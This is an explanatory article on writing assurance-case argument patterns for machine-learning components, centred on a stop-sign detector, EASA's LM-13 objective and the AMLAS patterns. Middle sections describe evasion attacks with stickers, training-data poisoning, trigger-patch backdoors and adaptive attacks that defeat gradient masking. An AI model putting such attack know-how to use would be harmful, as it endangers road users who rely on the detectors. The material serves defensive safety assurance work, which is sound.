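# Argument patterns for machine-learning assurance cases, and what they leave open about attackers and poisoned data

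## Assurance cases, argument patterns and attacks on learned models

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case or a security case when the property is safety or security. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group, ties the argument to "a defined application in a defined environment". For example, a claim that a car's brakes are safe means little unless it specifies the car, the roads and the speeds.

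Machine learning makes assurance arguments harder to write. Developers of conventional software work from a detailed specification that an assessor can check the program against, but developers of a learned model work mostly from data. They collect examples, such as correctly labelled photographs of road signs, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Standards and guidance call for these models to be robust. Researchers have responded with argument patterns, reusable outlines of an assurance case that turn a general instruction into claims that evidence can support.

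In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) set out one such method, the University of York's six-stage AMLAS, and explain why they build it on safety cases. Standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases, and engineers in aerospace, rail and defence also use them. Paterson and colleagues also see a precedent in the years when software spread quickly through safety-related systems. A new technology has no settled safety practice and its designs vary widely, so following a checklist proves little. The developer has to show people outside the project why the result is safe enough, and a written argument lets them find the step they disagree with.

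### Reading an argument in GSN

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is the most popular notation for this, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024). The factory press example in the working group's guidance shows how to read a GSN diagram.

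The top rectangle, called a *goal*, contains the claim that the press is acceptably safe to operate within a particular plant. The parallelogram under it, called a *strategy*, describes how the argument addresses each operating hazard that the engineers identified. The next rectangle contains the claim that one of these hazards, the drive machinery trapping an operator's hands, has been sufficiently mitigated. The claim below that is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. The last node is a circle, called a *solution*, that refers to an item of evidence, such as the record of an inspection that found the cage in place.

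Arrows with solid heads lead down from each claim to its support. Whoever draws them asserts that the lower claims, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. In the press argument, the doubtful step is near the top, because the strategy covers only the hazards that the engineers identified. If they missed one, every lower claim could be true and the press could still injure someone.

An author can deal with this openly by attaching an *assumption*, an oval marked A, that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", meaning the author admits that the argument depends on it and offers no support for it. The two remaining elements are the *context*, a rounded rectangle that might hold the list of hazards, and the *justification*, an oval marked J that gives the reason for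 a choice. Arrows with hollow heads connect all three to the goal or strategy they qualify. An assumption or context applies to that goal or strategy and the whole argument beneath it, while a justification applies only to the goal or strategy itself.

Authors can also hide a premise unintentionally. Suppose the strategy for the press read "argument over all hazards, which our analysis found in full". The strategy would then include a claim that the analysis found every hazard, and nothing below it would support that claim, because the goals under a strategy support the goal above it, not the strategy's own wording. The working group warns that such claims remain undeveloped and unacknowledged. It also says plainly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make the argument true.

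### What a pattern adds

An argument pattern keeps the structure of an argument and replaces the particulars with placeholders. An author *instantiates* the pattern by filling the placeholders with the facts and evidence of one system. The GSN standard contains a small example, adapted from an older pattern for software safety. Its top claim is that some software is acceptably safe to operate within some system. If the placeholders are filled with "fuel control software" and "engine system", the pattern requires one claim about each hazard to which the software may contribute, here fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion. For an aircraft's brake control software, the same pattern produces three claims, one each about running off the side of the runway, running off its end, and a fire from overheated brakes. Under each hazard, the pattern requires a further claim for every way in which the software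 could contribute to it.

A few extra marks tell the author what to do at each point.

| Mark | Appearance | What the author must do |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Words in curly brackets, with a small triangle under the node | Replace the general term with the facts of one system |
| Multiplicity | Solid ball on an arrow | Repeat the branch, for example once per hazard |
| Option | Hollow ball on an arrow | Decide whether the branch applies |
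| Choice | Solid diamond, often with a label such as "1 of 3" | Pick among alternative lines of support |
| Undeveloped element | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | Supply the support that is still missing |
| Assurance claim point | Solid square on an arrow, or on a node that refers to a document or other artefact | Give a separate argument for confidence in that link or artefact |

The last two marks also occur in ordinary assurance cases. In the press argument, a solid square on the arrow under the top goal would lead to a separate argument that addressing the listed hazards is enough, and a square on the circle would lead to reasons for trusting the inspection record. A finished case should normally contain no placeholders, balls or solid diamonds, but an author may leave a hollow diamond in place on purpose. A case can therefore have every placeholder filled in and still lack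 support for one of its claims.

Patterns are attractive because assurance cases can be long and slow to write. Odu and colleagues cite an estimate that the case for an air-traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents, and they note that drafting and revising a case by hand can take months. Paterson and colleagues expect reuse to reduce the effort each new case takes and to spread good practice from one project to the next. Patterns mostly save work on the structure of the case. Someone who knows the system must still find the evidence and fit it to the claims, which Odu and colleagues describe as largely manual and error-prone work.

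Paterson and colleagues argue for reusing assurance arguments, but warn that reuse can lead to dangerous outcomes when people use an argument inappropriately. Their remedy is to write explicit patterns, because doing so forces an author to separate the essence of the argument from the details of the original application. How much this helps depends on what accompanies the pattern's diagram. The GSN standard recommends stating when the pattern applies and what work remains after someone has applied it. An engineer who copies only the diagram gets neither statement, and filling in the blanks will not reveal a bad fit. For example, if the pattern's author considered only accidents, an engineer can still fill in every blank for a system that people have reason to attack.

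### Two meanings of robustness

The word "robust" makes this mistake easy to make. Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with an object detector in a self-driving car. The detector draws a box around each object in a camera image and labels it, for example as a "stop sign". If it misses the sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. Because the car drives in the open world, nobody can collect images of every variation in weather, light and sensor noise that it will meet. *Robustness to natural variation* means that the detector keeps its performance when its inputs differ from the training data in such ways.

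A model has *adversarial robustness* if it keeps its performance when someone chooses the inputs to cause an error. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use "robustness" in this sense in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2). They describe robustness as a learned system's ability to withstand challenges to its security and privacy, and they exclude failures that arise without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy. Two documents can therefore both require a robust model and have no requirement in common.

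Let *x* be an image of a stop sign and *h*(*x*) the detector's output. For natural variation, *x* is drawn at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, and we measure the probability that *h*(*x*) is wrong, averaged over those conditions. For an opponent, we consider the worst case, which is whether any change *d* that the opponent can make causes *h*(*x* + *d*) to be wrong. Suppose tests show that the detector misses one image in ten thousand. An engineer thinking about fog can treat that as a failure rate and compare it with a target. But an opponent who discovers why the detector missed that image can reproduce the cause at a busy junction, where every car with the same detector will encounter it.

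Accidental and deliberate changes to an input may look alike. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to get past it, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. A bad camera also blurs images, and testing a model on randomly blurred images gives evidence about how it handles such a camera. The test doesn't show what happens when an attacker tries different blurs until one works.

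### The vocabulary of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The report's glossary covers data poisoning and backdoors but has no entry for threat model, evasion, adaptive attack or robustness, so definitions of those terms would have to come from the body of the report.

A *threat model* describes what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. For the stop-sign detector, it might describe a person who wants cars to run one particular stop sign, owns a copy of the detector, and can put things on the sign but cannot touch the training data or the car's software. In the NIST taxonomy, this attacker's goal is an integrity violation, which means forcing the system to give outputs that serve the attacker. The other two goals are making the system unavailable and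 extracting private information. If the copy of the detector gives the attacker full knowledge of the model and its training, this is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. White-box attacks assume a great deal, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study them to test a system against the worst case.

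An *evasion attack* is a change to an input at run time, made to cause a wrong output. In the standard example, which the taxonomy describes, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on real road signs and caused a model to misclassify them. An object detector such as the one in the AMLAS example is harder to attack than a model that only classifies, because the attack has to succeed in several candidate boxes of different sizes and keep working as the distance, angle and light change while the car approaches. Researchers have also managed this, with an attack called ShapeShifter.

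In *data poisoning*, the attacker acts earlier, adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, someone with access to the labels could mark a batch of stop signs as give-way signs, so that the model learns the wrong label for them. A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to images with the patch.

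Poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary tests. A backdoor may not, because the attacker chooses a trigger that is rare in normal use, and the model works well without it. A high score on a clean test set is therefore some evidence against general degradation but very little evidence against a backdoor.

An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Many evasion attacks use the model's gradients to calculate which small change to an image will move the output furthest towards an error. Some developers built defences that hide these gradients, but several failed when attackers who knew about the trick calculated an approximation instead. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers often publish a defence after testing it against weak attackers, and stronger attacks break it later. They add that widely used learning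 algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, so the evidence for most defences is only that they seem to work. The strength of a claim of adversarial robustness therefore depends heavily on who attacked the model and how hard they tried.

An argument about the stop-sign detector needs premises that nobody had to write down for the factory press. One is that no change within the opponent's power will hide the sign from the detector. Another is that nobody has tampered with the training data. A pattern may include such a premise as a goal and specify the evidence needed to support it. It may instead mark the premise with a hollow diamond, which leaves the author to support it, or state it as an assumption for the reader to accept. If the pattern has no node for the premise, an author can fill in every placeholder without learning that something is missing. Which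 premises about attackers does a pattern based on robustness guidance support, which does it mark as open, and which does it omit?

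## Turning a clause of guidance into claims and evidence

An assurance case makes claims about a product, but standards and guidance mostly consist of instructions to developers, so someone has to work out which claim each instruction supports. Sometimes this is easy. DO-178B, a 1992 standard for aircraft software, requires developers to review their source code for, among other things, variables that the program uses before giving them a value. The corresponding claim is that the program contains no such variables, and the review record is evidence for it. Graydon and Kelly (2013) use this example in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* to explain how they turn a standard into an argument. An instruction to verify that a model is robust takes more work, because the developer must first decide what the model has to be robust against.

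### From clause to claim

Graydon and Kelly designed their method to evaluate whole standards, but a developer can adapt it to a single clause:

1. Identify what the clause requires. This may be an activity (test the model), a document (write a test report), a property (the model detects stop signs in fog) or a measured level (it detects 99% of them).
2. Write the claim about the product that the clause should help to establish.
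3. Record the scope as context: the version of the product, the conditions of use and the definitions of any special terms.
4. Write down why meeting the clause would support the claim.
5. Attach the evidence, and check that it bears on the claim and doesn't merely show that somebody did some work.
6. Mark what is missing, as an undeveloped goal or as an assumption.

The claim about the product may not appear anywhere in the standard. Graydon and Kelly start from what people want to conclude when a product conforms, because they want to evaluate the standard as people will use it. If people use it for two purposes, Graydon and Kelly evaluate it twice. They keep the standard's wording as far as they can, even where it is confusing. They also leave out any step of reasoning that the standard skips, so flaws in the standard show up as flaws in the argument. A developer writing a case for a real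 product has to repair them.

The reason a clause supports a claim is often the hardest part to find. For about two decades, complying with DO-178B was the main way to get software approved for commercial aircraft (Holloway 2015, *Explicate '78*), yet the document gives little or no rationale for how a particular objective contributes to safety. Its successor, DO-178C, likewise aims to guide the production of software that performs its intended function with enough confidence in its safety to satisfy airworthiness requirements. Explicate '78 was a NASA project for the US Federal Aviation Administration to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit.

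Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, the project's final report, draw that argument in a notation close to GSN. They call a claim a conclusion, the statements that support it premises, and the reason the premises support it a *warrant*. One high-level conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. A much more specific one is that the developers have identified their configuration items, the files and documents whose versions they must control. A list of these items is enough to establish the specific conclusion, but the warrant has to explain what the list has to do with safety. One plausible explanation is that without version control, the program on the aircraft might not be the one the developers tested.

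Holloway and Graydon found the warrants in DO-178C difficult to discern, and observed that its argument ultimately relies on the system requirements and a separate safety process. Software could therefore meet every objective and still be dangerous because it correctly implements a bad requirement. Robustness guidance has the same limit. It can call for testing a stop-sign detector in fog, but the number of missed signs a car can tolerate has to come from the car's safety analysis.

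### Arguing conformance or arguing the property

A developer who has followed a clause can claim conformance ("we followed the clause") or a property ("the model behaves safely").

Conformance lets an assessor compare the developer's work with a published text and hold competitors to the same demands. It is also useful where nobody can measure the property of interest directly. Graydon and Kelly contrast DO-178B with the standard for XML, a file format. The XML standard is fit for purpose if it clearly separates conforming files from the rest. Nobody can directly measure how much a piece of software contributes to an aircraft's safety, so DO-178B specifies features of the software and of the process that produced it. Such a standard is fit for purpose only if conformance helps assessors decide whether the software is safe enough.

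The meaning of a conformance claim is less obvious than it seems. *Arguing Conformance* (Graydon, Habli and colleagues, 2012) gives three reasons: developers have to interpret requirements to fit their application, some standards deliberately leave options open, and goal-based standards state only high-level principles. Two developers can therefore do quite different things and both conform to the same text. Conformance may also fail to carry over to a new use. In the paper's hypothetical example, an aircraft reuses an operating system designed for cars, and the designers and regulators need to know whether the properties that made it safe enough in a car also make it safe enough in an aircraft. The paper recommends that developers also write an explicit argument for conformance, so that an assessor can see how they interpreted each requirement.

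A property argument addresses the safety question directly, and its author can fit it to the system. But the author may choose an argument that makes the product look good, and the assessor then has to know enough about the technology to object. Most cases will need both kinds of claim, and keeping them separate is important.

Suppose the top goal in a diagram is "the detector is robust in adverse conditions". Beneath it is the goal "the team carried out the required robustness verification", and beneath that a circle for the signed test report. The lower goal is about the team's conformance to the guidance rather than a property of the detector. If the detector failed half its tests, the team would still have carried out the verification and the report would still exist, so the lower goal would be true and the top one false.

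The fix is to replace the lower goal with a claim about results, such as "the detector met its target on this test set". The record of how the team worked can then be attached to an assurance claim point on the evidence.

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) arranges its pattern in much this way. The main claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in a defined operating context, and the paper insists that evidence of good general performance is not enough. Separate arguments at the assurance claim points show that the developers' activities produced sound requirements, data and models. One claim in the worked example is that the training process "ensures" that the model is sufficiently robust to real-world situations. That is a strong claim, because training may aim at robustness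 and fail to achieve it. A neighbouring claim, that the developers have identified situations in which the model is not robust, is more modest and probably more useful to a reviewer.

Graydon and Kelly tried to find out how well conformance supports a property in practice. They captured the argument from conformance to adequate security in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products. They then criticised it much as a reviewer would criticise a safety argument, looking for vague wording, hidden assumptions, known fallacies, supposedly independent lines of reasoning that rest on the same support, and useful evidence that the standard fails to require. They checked each problem against the text to make sure it lay in the standard and not in their reconstruction.

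They reported 121 issues, ranging from vague wording to failures to require evidence that would have substantially increased confidence. The number is striking because experts had already reviewed and revised the standard several times, but it doesn't measure how insecure evaluated products are. The inventors of the method applied it to only one standard and relied on their own judgement of what counted as an issue. They also left out the standard's companion volume on evaluation methods, which might have contained some of the missing explanations. Still, the study shows fairly well that careful readers can miss gaps that become visible when somebody writes a standard out as an argument.

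Graydon and Kelly use a rule called "as confident as reasonably practicable" to decide whether a standard should require more evidence. When evidence is neither plainly sufficient nor grossly insufficient, a developer must supply any useful further evidence unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the remaining risk multiplied by the expected gain in confidence. Graydon and Kelly concede that the rule is not universally recognised, but it gives an author a reason to fill some gaps before others. For example, a few days of trying to fool a stop-sign detector cost little compared with the harm if the detector is easy to fool.

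### The EASA robustness objective

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes a free concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02, released in March 2024, covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not yet definitive, and it is preparing formal rules. It opened a consultation on 10 November 2025 on detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, according to *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech civil aviation authority. EASA presents these specifications as its response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. A second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules, as EASA told the trade press in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

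Developers work from the concept paper, but no regulatory guidance yet covers the tools and methods for meeting its objectives, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

Under the robustness objective, LM-13, developers should verify "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" and document how they did so. EASA has no authority over cars, but this wording is not specific to aircraft, so it can be used for the stop-sign detector.

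The clause requires verifying robustness and documenting the verification, but it sets no level of robustness that the product must reach. Taken literally, it would be satisfied by a team that tested its detector and documented a poor result. The claim about the product has to come from EASA's glossary, which defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under all foreseeable conditions". For the detector, the claim is that it keeps its required performance in adverse conditions.

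The glossary also defines adverse conditions by listing several kinds of case. An edge case is rare in one respect, such as heavy snow. A corner case is rare in at least two, such as heavy snow with the sun low behind the sign. Singular points are places where a mathematical function stops behaving smoothly. Out-of-distribution cases come from a different distribution than the training data, for instance from a country whose signs the developers never photographed. The list ends with adversarial cases. As a means of compliance, EASA suggests testing every kind of case, and it gives snow and fog as examples for computer vision.

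A developer could turn all this into the following argument.

| Node | Content for the stop-sign detector | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The trained detector keeps its required performance in adverse conditions | LM-13, read with EASA's definition of robustness |
| Context | The detector's version, and the roads, weather, light and speeds for which its developers designed it | The operational design domain, which EASA asks for in other objectives |
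| Context | The list of adverse conditions, including adversarial cases | EASA's glossary |
| Context | The required performance, for example a maximum rate of missed signs | The car's safety analysis |
| Strategy | Argue separately over each kind of adverse condition | The author |
| Justification | The kinds need different tests, and success on one is weak evidence about another | The author |
| Goal and evidence | The detector meets its target at singular points and in edge and corner cases; results of tests in snow, fog and low sun | Means of compliance for LM-13 |
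| Goal and evidence | The detector meets its target on out-of-distribution inputs; results on images from outside the training distribution | Means of compliance for LM-13 |
| Goal and evidence | The detector meets its target on the adversarial cases that testers found; results of the search for them | Means of compliance for LM-13 |
| Assumption | The tests in natural conditions represent the conditions that the car will meet | The author |
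| Goal with a hollow diamond | No change within a specified opponent's power hides a stop sign from the detector | Missing from LM-13 |

Most of the unstated reasoning is in the assumption that the foggy test images are chosen well enough for the detector's results on them to indicate how it will do in other fog. Engineers can support this assumption by comparing the images with records of the weather on the car's routes. If they do, the assumption should become a goal with its own evidence. This comparison doesn't help against an attacker, who looks for inputs the testers did not try.

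### Whether "adverse conditions" includes an opponent

The glossary lists adversarial cases, so a developer who tests only in snow and fog has not covered EASA's own term. But the term does not clearly involve an attacker. EASA describes adversarial test cases as ones that do not come from the requirements but may affect the component's expected behaviour, so a tester could write them by guesswork, with no attacker in mind. Picardi and colleagues use the word even more loosely when they ask an assurance team to take "an adversarial approach", meaning to look for difficult and rare edge cases.

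Elsewhere in the concept paper, EASA comes closer to a real attack by suggesting optimisation tools that mimic an adversary searching for an input to defeat the model. The developers could then add the inputs they find to the training data and retrain, but this produces a new model, so they would have to repeat the search before claiming anything about it. In the chapter on information security, EASA also refers to the LM-13 tests as a way to check for evasion.

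Even so, LM-13 does not require a threat model, so a team could run a weak search, find nothing and report success. The more demanding claim in the last row of the table does need one, and the material for it is in the security objectives. IS-01 requires the applicant to identify security risks that affect safety, and the suggested means of compliance list evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which someone probes the model with crafted inputs to learn how it works. IS-02 requires a documented approach to reducing those risks, and IS-03 requires the applicant to verify that the approach works.

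"Adverse conditions" therefore includes the kind of inputs an attacker might use, but LM-13 itself does not mention an attacker. Whoever writes the argument has to connect the two chapters, most simply by supporting the undeveloped goal with claims drawn from the security objectives. That support may be hard to obtain. According to EASA, no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and the initial protection of a machine-learning system may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology.

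Another gap is which model the testers attack. LM-13 applies to the *trained model*, which engineers then convert and optimise into an *inference model* that runs on the vehicle's hardware. EASA repeats the robustness objective for the inference model as IMP-10, in nearly the same words. This time its suggested tests include edge, corner and out-of-distribution cases but omit adversarial cases, although the glossary's definition of adverse conditions would still include adversarial cases.

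The omission may be justified, because another objective, IMP-06, requires the applicant to verify that conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties. A developer could therefore argue that adversarial robustness survives conversion, but only if it was on the list of properties to preserve. Otherwise the case has evidence about the model before conversion and none about the converted model in the car. An author can avoid the problem by naming the inference model in the top goal, or by adding a goal that the two models respond alike to attacks.

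### Proofs as evidence

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. EASA's definition of a stable model is much stronger than any set of tests. Let *f* be the model, and *x* and *x′* two inputs. The model is stable if

‖*x′* − *x*‖ < *δ* implies ‖*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)‖ < *ε*.

In words, whenever two inputs differ by less than *δ*, the outputs differ by less than *ε*. The condition applies to every small change, whether a noisy camera or an attacker causes it. But for the corresponding objective, LM-12, EASA suggests test cases that cover anticipated disturbances such as sensor noise. A model could pass all of these tests and still violate the condition at an input between two tested ones.

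Formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sampling, can close that gap for some models and inputs. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers their use on neural networks. ISO sells the full text, but the public summary describes a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties. In an assurance case, such a proof would be a solution under the goal about adversarial cases, with the region of inputs it covers recorded as context. EASA considers these methods promising but, in the current state of research, limited to local evaluations. A proof about small changes to one photograph of a stop sign does not cover other photographs. It may also not cover stickers, which change a few parts of the image a lot. Research on certified robustness offers similar guarantees. Anyone who relies on any of these guarantees has to argue that an attacker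 cannot use inputs outside the region it covers.

### Two routes for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, can serve as the basis for a safety case but does not address machine learning. Car developers therefore have no robustness clause like EASA's LM-13 from which to derive a claim. In 2020, automotive researchers responded with their own argument pattern. They made it part of a wider approach to producing automotive safety cases and demonstrated it on a pedestrian-avoidance system.

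Their pattern starts from the safety requirements on a component that uses machine learning, and a team using it argues that the component implements them correctly. This is a property argument from the outset, so the team is less tempted to offer conformance instead. However, the team has no clause listing suitable tests, so it has to justify its choice of evidence from scratch. The argument also depends heavily on how the requirements are worded. "Detect every stop sign within 50 metres in daylight" applies, strictly speaking, to a sign that a vandal has covered with stickers. A team that reads it as a statement about ordinary signs will test on ordinary signs, and the finished diagram will not show which reading the team used.

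ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Its text is also available only for purchase, so this account again relies on ISO's public summaries. They describe a framework for the whole life cycle, from deriving safety requirements through data and verification to the evidence needed for the vehicle's assurance argument. So the argument is part of what the developer has to produce. Under EASA's approach, by contrast, a developer could meet LM-13 with a test report and build the argument around it later. Werner and colleagues accordingly treat meeting EASA's objectives as a prerequisite for an assurance case and warn that meeting only some of them will not complete the case.

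ISO lists the risks for 8800 as unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults in AI components, and does not mention attacks. An author could still include the stickered stop sign, since a detector that misses it has produced an insufficient output, whoever put the stickers there. But the usual evidence about insufficient outputs is an error rate over ordinary driving, which a deliberately altered sign would hardly affect.

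## Filling in the AMLAS patterns for a stop-sign detector

AMLAS divides the argument for a learned component into six patterns, one for each stage from defining the component's job to running it in a car. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the work in each stage and the pattern that an author fills in at the end of it. Paterson and colleagues updated the method in a 2025 article and applied it to the stop-sign detector.

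Both versions concentrate on off-line supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to models that learn from the results of their own actions. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) lists AMLAS among the industry guidance that applicants can consider for certified air systems.

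Each node in the patterns has a label that starts with its type (G for goal, S for strategy, C for context, A for assumption, J for justification, Sn for solution), and the first digit is its stage. For example, G5.1 is the top goal of stage 5.

The six patterns form one argument. The overall claim, G1.1, rests on an argument about developing the model, which begins in stage 2, and one about deploying it, in stage 6. The stage 2 pattern connects to the stage 5 pattern below it, where the author gives direct evidence about the model's behaviour to show that it meets each of its requirements. The patterns for stages 3 and 4, on data and training, attach to the stage 2 pattern at assurance claim points and give a reader reasons to trust how the developers made the model.

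### Stage 1: scoping the claim

G1.1 is the claim that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. The component is the trained model together with the hardware and software that run it. The author supplies four documents as context, describing the operating environment, the car and its architecture, the component, and the allocated requirements. Strategy S1.1 splits the argument into development and deployment. This pattern contains no solutions, because all the evidence comes in later stages.

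Most of the work is in setting the requirements. Paterson and colleagues start from the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles, which engineers could choose by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The number of signs along those miles then determines the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. Since the camera captures each sign in many frames, the engineers also work out how many frames the detector must get right for the car to respond. The distance at which it must do so depends on the car's maximum speed and its braking on a bad road. Paterson and colleagues give no figures for these steps, but they arrive at three requirements:

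- **SR1:** the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** the probability of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 is there because a car that stops for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. SR3 prevents errors such as a car stopping on a motorway for a sign that applies only to exiting traffic.

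The numbers can be judged only in the context of the whole car. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames per second. At 30 mph the car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so the detector gets roughly 180 chances to see the sign and may miss nine of them. On a road with no stop signs, a false detection rate just under 1% would still produce a false detection every three or four seconds. The car can tolerate this only if its decision software waits for matching detections in several frames before braking. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require authors to consider the architecture when they allocate requirements. A backup that doesn't use machine learning, or a human who can take over, may reduce what the learned component has to achieve.

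Paterson and colleagues add that an author may need to argue separately that each context document is adequate, but they leave these arguments out of the diagram to keep it readable. The omission could matter, since they also concede that an open-world environment is particularly hard to describe completely.

### Stage 2: requirements for the model

The top claim of stage 2, G2.1, is that the development of the model satisfies the allocated safety requirements. Those requirements are in metres, but the detector draws boxes in pixels, so developers have to translate them into requirements on the model. G2.3 is the claim that this translation is valid. Its evidence is an expert review, or a simulation of a car whose detector exactly meets the translated requirements. G2.2 is the claim that the model satisfies the translated requirements. Strategy S2.2 divides G2.2 into performance (G2.4) and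 robustness (G2.5), and stage 5 provides the evidence for both.

Paterson and colleagues measure performance with *mean average precision* (mAP), a common score for object detectors. To calculate it, a tester first decides which detections are correct by comparing each predicted box with the box a human labeller drew. The tester measures how well the two boxes match by intersection over union (IoU), the area both boxes cover divided by the area at least one of them covers. If both boxes are 40 pixels square and one is 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 1,200 pixels out of 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Testers often count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

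The tester then calculates two proportions. *Precision* is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real signs that it finds. The detector gives every box a confidence score, and accepting boxes with lower scores raises recall but usually lowers precision. *Average precision* summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision *P* against recall *R*:

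AP = ∫₀¹ *P*(*R*) d*R*.

Mean average precision (mAP) is normally averaged over classes of object, so for stop signs alone it is the average precision for that class. A perfect detector scores 1. The performance requirement in the example, MLR1, is a mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

A detector can meet MLR1 and still fail SR1. Suppose it never raises a false alarm but finds only 90% of the signs, however low the tester sets the confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, where its curve stops, so its average precision is 0.90. That meets MLR1, but if the test images resemble the frames in SR1, the detector misses one in ten of them, twice as many as SR1 allows. Paterson and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations and state that the author must show that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. The example shows that G2.3 is a substantial claim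 and that an expert's signature on a list of requirements may not be enough to support it.

SR3 is harder still. For a sign 0.75 metres wide, a predicted box of the right size with an IoU of at least 0.5 can be at most 0.25 metres out sideways, which is well within the limit. But a box with the right centre and sides only 71% of the correct length also has an IoU of 0.5. If the car judges distance from the size of that box, it will place a sign 80 metres away at about 113 metres.

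Paterson and colleagues propose calculating distances from the development images and showing that an overlap too poor for the mAP requirement also breaks SR3. The safety argument depends on the converse, that any error large enough to break SR3 also makes the model fail the mAP requirement.

The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the detector maintains the mAP required by MLR1 across the following conditions, whose ranges the developers agree on with domain experts.

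| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The author has to justify this choice of features and also decide whether "over" means on average or in each combination. If the detector's mAP is 0.10 in the 108 combinations with both heavy rain and heavy fog and 0.96 in the rest, the average is still about 0.91. An author who wants to claim that the detector is safe in heavy rain and heavy fog must require 0.90 in each combination, which needs far more test images.

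### Stage 3: data

G3.1 is the claim that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient. It covers the *development data* used for training, the *internal test data* that developers use to compare candidate models, and the *verification data*, which the developers do not see. One supporting claim, G3.2, is that the data requirements make it possible to develop a model that meets its safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues word this claim cautiously because no data can guarantee a safe model. A written justification supports G3.2.

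The other supporting claim, G3.3, is that the data meets those requirements. Strategy S3.2 divides this claim into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, each with its own validation results. The author supplies the data requirements (five in this example), the results, and a log of how the team collected, processed and augmented the data.

| Requirement | Property | Answer in the example | What a reviewer might still ask |
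|---|---|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's camera | Relevance | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Do the two cameras behave alike in glare and darkness? |
| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | Relevance | The team collected images in Germany and removes signs that UK roads don't have | Do the remaining signs stand where UK drivers see them? |
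| DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something obscures part of it | Accuracy | Labellers received training, and the team checked a random sample | Did the training cover signs? The example mentions obscured vehicles |
| DR4: equal numbers of samples for each sign in the Highway Code | Balance | The team merged rare wildlife signs into one class and used fewer of the many speed signs | Does merging classes affect any sign that matters for safety? |
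| DR5: samples for every viable combination of the listed conditions | Completeness | Heavy rain was scarce, so the team added synthetic images | Which combinations are still missing? |

DR5 is by far the most demanding requirement. It covers combinations of features, such as heavy rain on a damaged sign in the dark, so adding rainy images to fix a shortage in one feature is not enough. If all 1,728 combinations are viable, even ten images of each would mean 17,280 images of stop signs. Hawkins and colleagues calculate 16,856 combinations for a different road-sign example and accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems. They expect whoever writes the assurance case to identify the gaps and explain why they are harmless.

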